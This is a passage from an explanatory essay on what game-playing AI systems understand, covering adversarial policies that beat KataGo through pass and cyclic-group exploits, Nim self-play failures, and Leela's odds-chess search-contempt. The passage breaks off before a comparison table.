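The policies trained only against Smart still won far more than a quarter of their games against the other two scripts, so they had learned something that carried over. For Monte Carlo Q, Smart-only training did slightly better than training against saved versions, but the differences were only one to three percentage points and came from one training run each, so they could easily be due to chance. None of these tests used a strong opponent or tried to find a best response.

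The choice of test opponents matters even more in Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player loses by drawing the exploding kitten without a card to defuse it. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compared five training recipes for a two-player version. Recipe A-plus differed from recipe A only in having the learner play more games against fixed opponents and fewer against its past selves. B-grpo started by imitating several versions of a single program and then relied more on self-play. The 20 best policies from all five recipes competed in a playoff and also played four outside opponents: a random player, a script and two language models.

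| Recipe | Wins against random player | Wins against script | Language models' wins against it | Average playoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 93.9% | 97.3% | 7.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.8% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 89.6% | 93.2% | 11.6% | 5.4 |

A-plus had the best record of all five recipes against each of the four outsiders, but its three policies finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Ananda Kumar suggests that playing fixed opponents made them more robust against unfamiliar play but weaker against other trained policies.

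The outside opponents were not very strong, however. One language model only broke even with the random player, yet it beat the script in 74% of their games. A-plus had also trained against the random player and the script, so only the language models were new to it. A-plus may only have become better at beating weak players. Each recipe was also run with just one random seed, so another run might rank the recipes differently.

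Even within the playoff, the ranking below first place depended partly on how the scores were combined. One policy from recipe A had the second-highest rating, based on games won, but lost 11 of its 19 matches. It beat some opponents heavily and lost more narrowly to others. In 15% of the possible groups of three playoff policies, each policy beat one of the other two and lost to the other. The champion, from B-grpo, won all 19 of its matches, so Nash averaging would put all its weight on that policy and score the others only by their results against it, ignoring A-plus's success against the outsiders.

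Calling a policy "robust across opponents" is therefore meaningless without naming the opponents. A-plus was robust against four weak outsiders, and the B-grpo champion was robust against 19 trained rivals. The champion also won 92.2% of its games against the language models, statistically indistinguishable from A-plus's best result of 92.8%, so there is stronger evidence that the champion understands the game in general. Only a worst-case test doesn't require choosing a population, because it allows every possible opponent.

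## Go: the adversary that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

A learned attacker can find weaknesses that years of ordinary matches do not reveal. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, lost nearly every game to a policy that beginners can beat. Researchers call such an attacker an adversarial policy. It is trained against one frozen opponent and wins by getting that opponent to play badly. The idea comes from earlier experiments with simulated robots, where it is easier to see what the attacker is doing.

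### Robots that won without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked policies that controlled simulated humanoid robots and had learned through self-play. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner wins by crossing a finish line and a blocker wins by stopping it. The original blocker won 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained. The new blocker never stood up. It crumpled to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of games.

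The runner received the positions of the blocker's joints as input, so the researchers suspected that the blocker's posture was causing the falls. They fixed this input at a typical starting value so that the runner couldn't see what the blocker did. The blind runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. Against the original blocker, it lost 78% of games instead of 47%, so seeing the opponent was normally useful. Hiding the opponent helped the runner against the adversary, although it had ruined the Pong policies' play.

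An unfamiliar sight wasn't enough to make the runner fall over. A blocker that moved at random and one that kept its joints still each won less than 1% of games. Training had found the postures that made this runner fall, which is a kind of knowledge of the opponent but hardly knowledge of how to block. In a sumo game, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, though two others did better.

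Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but a new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original runner. The new adversary blocked the runner by lying on the ground and tripping it.

These robots were clumsier than people, so their failures might have reflected a general lack of skill. That explanation isn't available for KataGo.

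### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even with the best play. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are on the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that computers use, each player gets a point for every stone on the board and every empty point that only their stones surround. White gets a few extra points for moving second.

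### Training against KataGo

KataGo learned through self-play and, like AlphaGo, searches before each move, guided by a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest KataGo network at the time. They estimate that it played like a weak professional when it did not search, and better than any human when it used more than 128 visits.

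They trained a much smaller network to beat it:

1. The adversary starts with random settings and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
2. The adversary also searches before each move. Whenever the search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it gets KataGo's likely reply from KataGo's own network.
3. The adversary first plays an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version, and later to versions that search more.

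The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. But the second step gives it very good predictions of its opponent that it did not have to learn.

### The pass exploit

The first adversary took one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. Most of the scattered stones were hopeless, and human players would have agreed to remove them before counting. The computer rules automatically remove such stones only from territory that its owner would keep even if they passed for the rest of the game. Elsewhere the stones stayed on the board, so the empty points around them bordered both colours and KataGo scored nothing for those points.

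This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last non-pass move that it would win by an average of 135 points, but one pass later it lost by an average of 86.

KataGo's pass was a real mistake. A person with such a large lead might pass too, but Wang and colleagues had turned off KataGo's optional features for playing by human conventions, and they used a scoring rule that was common in its training and that its network received as an input. The mistake was rather shallow, though, and disappeared when KataGo searched with as few as 32 visits. Forbidding KataGo to pass while any useful move remained also prevented it, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

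### The cyclic exploit, move by move

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this protection. It found a more serious weakness, involving groups that form a closed loop. In one game that an expert analysed, the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move:

1. The adversary opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 90%.
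2. At move 20, the adversary begins to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. Elsewhere the adversary plays close to the edge, and KataGo takes control of the centre.
3. KataGo surrounds the small group with a chain of stones that eventually joins up with itself, forming a ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo leaves many of them unanswered.
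5. Up to move 189, KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and the adversary's next move makes the capture unavoidable.
6. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has lost too much to recover.

A player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

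The table shows the adversary's results with 600 visits a move of its own. "Protected" means that KataGo could not pass early.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search, protected | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, protected | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take over an hour a move on a good home computer. More search helps but doesn't solve the problem. In eight of ten tested positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning one. But in all five tested positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion.

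Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate of KataGo's training. An earlier version trained with only 7.6% already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. So the adversary did not win by training longer or searching deeper than KataGo.

The exploit also worked occasionally against other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which normally beat the best humans. In these games, the adversary's search still predicted the replies KataGo would have made, not those of its actual opponent.

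The adversary played very badly against people. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. It then played more than 2,300 games in a month on KGS, a public Go server, and ended with a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every amateur who plays normally, so results can be non-transitive even when one of the players is far above human level.

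### A human learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on KGS. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move.

Pelrine builds an inside group for the program to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and makes the capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This worked even when he gave JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to any human or machine. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

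The human results show that the exploit, unlike the habits that beat the scripted Ryu, is a general plan rather than a memorised sequence of moves.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that a small share of self-play games, at first about 0.08%, started from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but now built them at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

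Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, after a further year of training. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a new program that uses a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that with enough search the new program plays at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

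All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The table shows each adversary's training, including any inherited from earlier adversaries, as a share of its target's.

| Target | Attack | Share of target's training | Target's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
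| After nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New cyclic adversary | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's figure looks odd because the transformer was trained only briefly, while its adversary had already been trained extensively against KataGo. The adversary needed less additional training to beat the transformer than the transformer itself had received.

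The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to capture one in return. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. KataGo had trained under the rule, and its network received an input marking the forbidden moves.

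The defences did help KataGo, which after the nine rounds usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. The new cyclic adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the defended program had become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended network its training had started from. Tseng and colleagues also mention ResTNet, which combines convolutions with a transformer. Its developers found it more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable.

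### Does the adversary understand Go, or only KataGo?

The adversary must have learned something about Go, because it has to capture a large group while keeping enough territory to win. Wang and colleagues tried simpler attacks, such as playing at random, playing around the edge and mirroring KataGo's moves. Once KataGo could no longer pass early, these attacks almost never won, even when KataGo played without search. An adversary also evaluates some positions more accurately than KataGo does. In the 250 games with the pass exploit, that adversary's network estimated its chance of winning at 98.6%, and it won 98.8% of the games.

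But most of this knowledge applies only to a particular opponent. After the extra training against the May 2023 version of KataGo, the adversary's win rate against the original version fell from 97% to 56%. It also became less effective against some much weaker players. One very early version of KataGo became harder for it to beat as training went on, even as it got better at beating strong versions. The early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as beginners do. Although it seemed no better at detecting the trap, some of these moves happened to save the group the adversary was trying to capture.

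The adversary doesn't always seem to understand its own trick, either. An expert reviewed ten games the adversary had lost. In four of them, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo escape. This happened partly because the adversary's search assumed KataGo would reply without searching. It therefore predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, so delaying the capture looked safe in its search. The analysis doesn't rule out that the adversary also misjudges rings to some extent.

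So the adversary is a novice at Go with a lot of knowledge about KataGo, much of which it gets by querying KataGo's network. Its losses to people slightly understate its skill at Go, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when the opponent was human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the adversary did poorly even against unfamiliar versions of KataGo.

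Pelrine knew things that the adversary may not. He could explain the purpose of each step, so he could judge what to change when the position changed. With nine extra stones, for example, the program had his inside group surrounded from the start, and he had to adapt. He could predict the program's replies without access to its network, and he could use the attack on programs other than KataGo. On Hills's account of understanding, his ability to explain the attack and apply it to new cases is good evidence that he understood why it works. He also knew that the plan was bad Go. A strong human opponent would defend the ring, so he would play differently against one, whereas the adversary keeps setting the same trap.

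### Does KataGo know what a living group is?

Every Go player needs to tell which groups are alive, and KataGo's blunder suggests that it can't do this in general. The definition of a living group is the same for every shape, so a player who understands it can apply it to a ring as easily as to a line, as human beginners do.

Evidence from inside the network strengthens this argument. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that a group formed a complete ring in one position and a broken ring in the other. The change barely affected the score and did not affect which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best moves were. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was clearest in a few channels of the network's 26th layer, each of which holds a value for every point on the board. In pairs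 where the ring was broken in both positions, those channels did not stand out. KataGo's judgement of whether a group is alive therefore depends partly on whether the group forms a ring, even though the ring is irrelevant.

Wu has suggested that the network may count a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties. It counts them again and evaluates the group as very safe. If Wu is right, KataGo has learned a procedure that gives the right answer for most groups, but not the idea that the procedure is supposed to capture. The transformer's losses count somewhat against this explanation, since a transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, but it may have learned a similar procedure anyway.

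Rings are rare in normal play, and in self-play an opponent with the same blind spot never punishes the mistake. This probably explains how the weakness survived so much training, but it is a poor defence of KataGo's understanding. Most people rarely see a ring either, and they don't need special practice to deal with one. KataGo also kept failing after training on many examples. People would find the rings that beat the defended versions only slightly different from the ones in training and no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs learn easily.

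A more persuasive argument is that KataGo gets a great deal right. Nearly every game of Go depends on which groups live, and KataGo judges ordinary groups well enough to beat the best players in the world. By Dennett's test, the cyclic exploit is a local flaw in a broad competence, like the Super Smash Bros. network's trouble with crouching.

This reply shows that KataGo has a lot of knowledge about living groups, but not that this knowledge amounts to a general concept. People also supplied some of its knowledge. Go programs have trouble with ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, although a ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. KataGo handles them because its developer added separate code that works them out and passes the result to the network. He did the same for counting liberties.

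Another reply compares the blunder to an optical illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, but nobody concludes that people lack the concept of length. A single stone that completes a ring may create a similar illusion for KataGo's network. The main difference is that people can measure the lines and accept the result. KataGo's nearest equivalent to measuring is search, which corrected eight of the ten positions at 500,000 visits but none of the five harder ones at a billion. People can also learn once that the lines are equal and expect the same of similar drawings, while KataGo had to learn about new kinds of ring separately.

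Tseng and colleagues propose a test that helps separate KataGo's blunder from the mistakes that all players make. A program is not "human-robust" if an observer who knows everything could hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill, and that person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result without hindsight. A player who made the mistakes that professionals made before AlphaGo would still pass, since no ordinary player could have corrected them. KataGo fails easily, because an amateur who took over in time would capture the adversary's inside group and save the ring.

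The most plausible conclusion is that KataGo is extremely good at telling whether a group is alive when the group has a familiar shape. Its ability is still less general than that of a beginner who misjudges most difficult positions but can recognise a living ring. Whether KataGo's ability counts as a concept of a living group depends on how general a concept has to be.

### Shin Jin-seo's match

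In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul without using a trick of this kind. He had a two-stone handicap, so he began each game with two black stones already on the board. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts this lead at about 17 points. Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

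Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose the Flying Dagger, a long, complicated opening that settles much of the board early, leaving the opponent less room to catch up. The Flying Dagger had been a known weakness of Go programs, according to Wang and colleagues, and Wu had added many of its variations to KataGo's training. But Shin reportedly chose it to protect his lead, which makes sense against any stronger player. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he would lose. He won by 4.5 points. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that the third game had no fierce fighting. The players mostly competed for territory, and Shin won by 11.5 points.

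*'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. Players using the cyclic attack had already beaten it many times in unofficial games. The two achievements are very different, as the handicaps show. Shin received two stones and still lost one game in three, whereas Pelrine, a weaker player, gave a version of KataGo nine stones and won.

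The match shows that Shin knows a great deal about Go, because he had to hold his lead against an opponent that punishes small mistakes. He needed a head start and more time, so it doesn't show that he is better than KataGo. He also used some knowledge of his opponent. According to the Chinese report, when KataGo starts a fight, it has almost always found a good continuation already, so a human who is ahead does best to avoid fighting. Shin's approach would also work against a strong human, but the cyclic attack wouldn't, because a strong human would see it coming and defend.

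## Nim: checking a policy against a known winning rule

Nim is much simpler than Go, and Charles Bouton published its complete solution in 1901. A researcher can therefore check every move a policy makes in Nim, whoever the opponent is and whether or not the policy wins. Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so researchers had to rely mainly on the games KataGo lost to infer what it had learned.

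Two players share several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

### The winning rule

To find a winning move, write each heap's size in binary and add up the columns without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. A column's total is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The rule is to leave the opponent a total of zero in every column. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sum is:

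| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 010, or 2. Of the player's 12 possible moves, only cutting the 3 to 1 wins. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, whose total is zero.

The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap. If the total is zero, any move changes at least one digit of that heap, so the new total can't be zero. If the total isn't zero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost column where the total is 1. The player can flip that heap's digits in every column where the total is 1. This makes the heap smaller, so it is a legal move, and it makes the total zero. An empty board has a total of zero, so a player who keeps leaving a total of zero eventually takes the last counter.

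Suppose the player makes a mistake and cuts the 5 to 4, leaving 3, 4 and 4. The opponent has 11 possible moves, and the only winning one is to take the whole heap of 3. An opponent who moves at random chooses it one time in 11 on average. If it does, the player can take one counter at a time from the two equal heaps, and the opponent has to find the only winning reply among seven moves, then among five, then among three. A player who made this mistake in every game but otherwise played as well as possible would lose to a random opponent, on average, only once in 11 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 1,155 games. A high win rate against weak opponents is therefore weak evidence that a player has learned the rule.

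### Champions and experts

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022; published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026) distinguishes two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the game's standard starting position. An expert consistently makes an optimal move in any position that can arise in legal play.

A champion needn't be an expert, because it can steer the game towards positions it knows. Zhou and Riis give the example of a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. After that, every move removes a single counter, and the opponent is the first to have no move left. A champion only has to memorise the opening move. An expert also has to know the right move when the heap of two is still there and, say, 57 single counters remain, which depends on whether the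 number of single counters is odd or even.

Measuring exploitability doesn't reveal this gap. If a player always wins from the starting position, no opponent can exploit it in games that start there, however badly it would play from other positions.

### What self-play learned

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi entirely through self-play. Zhou and Riis built a similar program for Nim. Like KataGo, it uses a network to guide its search, which runs 50 to 100 simulations per move. Training brings the network's suggested moves closer to the search's choices, and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual results. If the network's guidance is poor, the search is poor too, and the network has little to learn from.

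The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added heaps of 11 and 13.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Network's favourite move | Winner predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | Wins in roughly 40% of positions, far better than random choice | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Smaller advantage over random choice | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | Almost no better than random choice | About 50% |

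The decline came much earlier than the researchers had expected. The original preprint of *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that they had anticipated failure on boards with 50 or more heaps.

The network's predictions of the winner are hard to interpret. The player to move can win in 3,456 of the 3,840 five-heap positions, so a network that always predicted a win would also score 90%. Zhou and Riis treat 50% as chance, which is right only if about half the positions they tested were wins. On the larger boards, more than 92% of all positions are wins. The network correctly rated some moves as winning and others as losing, so it did more than always predict a win, but its choice of moves is better evidence of the decline.

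The program's rating against its own past versions rose on all three boards, although it levelled off on seven heaps after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis use this rating to measure progress towards becoming a champion, but it is a weak measure because a champion must succeed against any opponent, not just its own earlier versions. The first player can win from all three starting positions, so a stricter test would be to let the program move first against an opponent that follows the winning rule.

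Two five-heap positions show how unevenly the program learned the game. From the starting heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the network gave 97.9% probability to taking the whole heap of 9, which wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the 9, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. More search barely helped, as the program tried the winning move about once in 65,536 simulations and fewer than ten times in over 4 million. When the program moves first, it takes the 9 and never meets this position, but an opponent who moves first can create it by taking two counters from the 7.

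On seven heaps, the network gave nearly equal probabilities to all the opening moves, and the four it rated highest were all losing moves. Even after more than 4 million simulations, the program did not favour any of the three winning moves.

### Reinforcement learning or parity?

Zhou and Riis blame the program's failure on parity, or whether a number is odd or even. The rule requires a player to find the parity of every binary column, and one unseen heap can change it. Networks readily learn from partial clues, but parity provides almost none. In Go, by contrast, seeing most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead.

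The failure could also have come from reinforcement learning itself, for instance because the program explored too few positions. To test this, Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on five heaps. In one, they replaced the network with tables that stored a separate policy and prediction for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables' top-ranked move was correct about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's, although both predicted the winner with about the same accuracy. So self-play on this board produced enough information to choose much better moves than the network did.

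The other experiment used a modified game in which one player could take counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time to make one's own supply last. The same kind of network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training.

The second experiment makes it unlikely that a bug or a poor representation of the board caused the failure. It is weaker evidence that parity was the cause, because the altered game is easier overall. A player can win it by following a single rule, so a network might master it and still struggle with a complicated rule that doesn't involve parity.

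*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) provides stronger evidence by removing self-play. Riis trained networks on a million positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, and every position was labelled with all its winning moves. A network that saw only the current board chose a winning move about 8% of the time on new positions. A similar network that also saw the board before the opponent's last move eventually reached almost 100%.

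In these examples, the earlier board always had a total of zero, so the second network only had to cancel the opponent's change. For instance, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 have a total of zero. If the opponent cuts the 5 to 4, only the last binary digit of the total changes. The player can change it back by cutting the 3 to 2, without computing the total for the whole board.

Despite these results, some networks can learn the rule. In 2017, the mathematician Harvey Friedman asked in *AI Challenge* whether a computer could work out perfect Nim play for itself. The AI researcher John Schulman responded by training two kinds of network to calculate the total directly, and both succeeded with up to ten heaps. His networks read one heap at a time, so they only had to update a running total. They also received the heaps in binary, which *NIM/Deep Learning* (Shipman, 2017) calls cheating because it gives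 away part of the solution. Zhou and Riis had instead shown their network a separate 1 for each counter. Binary input alone isn't enough, though, because Riis's networks also received it and the one that saw a single board still failed.

Riis also proved that a restricted class of shallow networks can't play perfectly on boards of every size when given only the current board. Neither his trained networks nor Schulman's belong to this class, so the proof identifies a possible obstacle but doesn't show why any particular trained network failed.

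### From missed moves to a missing principle

Riis said in a Queen Mary University of London announcement that impressive performance doesn't prove that a system has learned the underlying principle. A player can also know the rule and still miss winning moves. A person who adds seven heaps in their head will sometimes make a mistake, but will usually find it with more time. The seven-heap program chose moves little better than at random, and millions of simulations did not help it in the starting position, which is good evidence that it had not learned the rule.

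The kind of mistake a network makes can matter more than the number of mistakes. Partway through training, Riis's two-board network chose a winning move in only about 54% of 100,000 test positions. But in all but two of its 46,206 failures, the value was wrong only in the last of its four binary digits. Its choices already followed much of the rule, which counting only winning moves would have missed.

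A player can also choose winning moves without knowing the rule. Someone who leaves two equal heaps can win by copying each of the opponent's moves in the other heap, which takes no binary arithmetic. Cancelling the opponent's last change does the same for more heaps, but it works only if the total was zero before the opponent moved. Riis describes a player who cancels changes when possible and otherwise takes one counter from the first heap that isn't empty. Given a single heap of two, this player takes one counter and loses, although taking both would have won immediately.

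Testing a player on many unfamiliar boards would expose these tricks, but even perfect play on every board wouldn't show that the player knows why the rule works. Riis used an algorithm to set the weights of a network that reads the heaps one by one and wins from every winnable position. Such a network has a compact rule instead of a list of answers, and Beckmann and Queloz would count that towards principled understanding. On Hills's account, a player who understands why the rule works should also be able to adapt it to a similar case.

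One such case is Nim with a limit of two counters per turn. A heap of three no longer matters, because whenever one player takes one or two counters from it, the other can take the rest. Each heap therefore counts only as its remainder after division by three, so heaps of 3, 4 and 5 count as 0, 1 and 2. Cutting the 5 to 4 now wins, because it leaves remainders of 0, 1 and 1, whose Nim-sum is zero. In ordinary Nim that move loses, and the only winning move is to cut the 3 to 1, which loses under the new limit. A program that only applies the ordinary rule would get this wrong, but a person who knew why the rule worked could figure out the change.

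### Games without a known solution

Chess has no known winning rule, but its endgame tables can be used to check play in positions with up to seven pieces. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) proposed using these positions to examine AlphaZero, much as Zhou and Riis used the total to examine their program. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used the tables to identify people's mistakes in recorded games.

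Chess endgames are a less complete test than Nim, because a player may handle seven-piece endgames perfectly and still misjudge a full board. Failure is also harder to interpret. Some of these endgames take more than 500 moves to win, and no known simple principle lets a player find the moves, so a program that misses such a win may still understand endgames as well as anyone does.

A proven forced checkmate also gives a correct answer to check a policy against, even with many pieces on the board. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in a composed puzzle after examining 60 million positions.

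Researchers can look for contradictions even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of chess positions before and after mirroring the board, which shouldn't change who is winning. If the two evaluations differ, at least one must be wrong. Consistency alone isn't evidence of knowledge, because a program that rated every position as a draw would pass this check too.

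Riis suggests extending the Nim tests to games that mathematicians have only partly solved. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid along with everything above it and to its right, and whoever takes the bottom-left corner loses. A proof shows that the first player can win on any grid larger than one square, but it doesn't give the winning moves. Researchers can calculate those moves on small boards, train a program on some of the boards and test it on sizes left out of its training. On boards too large to solve, they could only compare it with other strong players, so wins would again be the main evidence.

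## Chess at odds: unsound moves chosen to beat weaker players

A player who makes a losing move in Nim probably doesn't know the winning rule, but a strong chess player may make an unsound move on purpose, having seen the refutation and doubting that the opponent will find it. Some versions of Leela Chess Zero rely on such moves when they play at odds, starting the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen. They should lose to sound play, so they can win only through their opponents' mistakes, yet they often beat grandmasters.

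When a position is lost, every move loses against perfect play. Leela therefore gives up nothing in theory by choosing a move that an engine rates as worse, which makes odds chess an extreme case of safe exploitation. In practice, the choice matters a lot. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions on home computers, gives an example in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Black could either give up a rook or make a king move that allowed a forced checkmate. Kaufman preferred the king move because anyone could win with the extra rook, but even a grandmaster might miss the sacrifice that began the checkmate.

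*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes some typical choices. Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, though this worsens its position, and it steers towards pawn structures that people have rarely played. Some of this is just good technique for the side with fewer pieces. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Kaufman argues that a player who is behind should avoid equal exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be down 9 to 8 in material than 5 to 4.

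### Learning from imitation humans

The first odds versions used an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt. As Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains, the user enters the rating gap between the players, and the program adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw or loss to match. The method worked less well as more pieces were removed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to treat missing bishops as still on the board, and it did not account for the weaknesses their absence left among its pawns.

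The developers then trained special networks, as they describe in Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. They start with a strong Leela network and generate 100,000 to 500,000 games in which a Leela network gives odds to a network that imitates people, such as Maia. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns odds play for one colour and human-like play for the other. When it looks ahead, it therefore predicts that the opponent will reply roughly as a person would.

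### Search-contempt

Leela's ordinary search works much like AlphaGo's and treats both sides alike, so a longer search evaluates each move against better replies. Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that this is a problem at odds because a deep search finds that every move loses, then picks the one that would last longest against a top engine. The developers therefore kept the search short, at about 800 positions a move for queen odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

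Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved much of this problem by treating the two sides differently:

1. On Leela's turns, the search works as usual and gives more visits to moves that turn out well.
2. On the opponent's turns, it also works as usual until it has visited the position a set number of times. The settings in notune's *LeelaQueenOdds* put this limit at 40 visits, out of a total search of 15,000 positions when Leela plays White.
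3. The search then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received.
4. On later visits, it picks the opponent's reply at random in those proportions, even if it has since found that one reply is much better than the rest.

If a reply received n of the first L visits, the search fixes its probability at n/L from then on. Suppose Leela is considering a trap, and the opponent's most natural reply received 30 of the first 40 visits while a quiet defensive move received the other ten. Deeper analysis then shows that Leela wins after the natural reply and loses after the quiet one. An ordinary search would shift its visits to the quiet move and give the trap a low value. Search-contempt still assigns the natural reply a 75% probability, so it values the trap at about three-quarters of a win.

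Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

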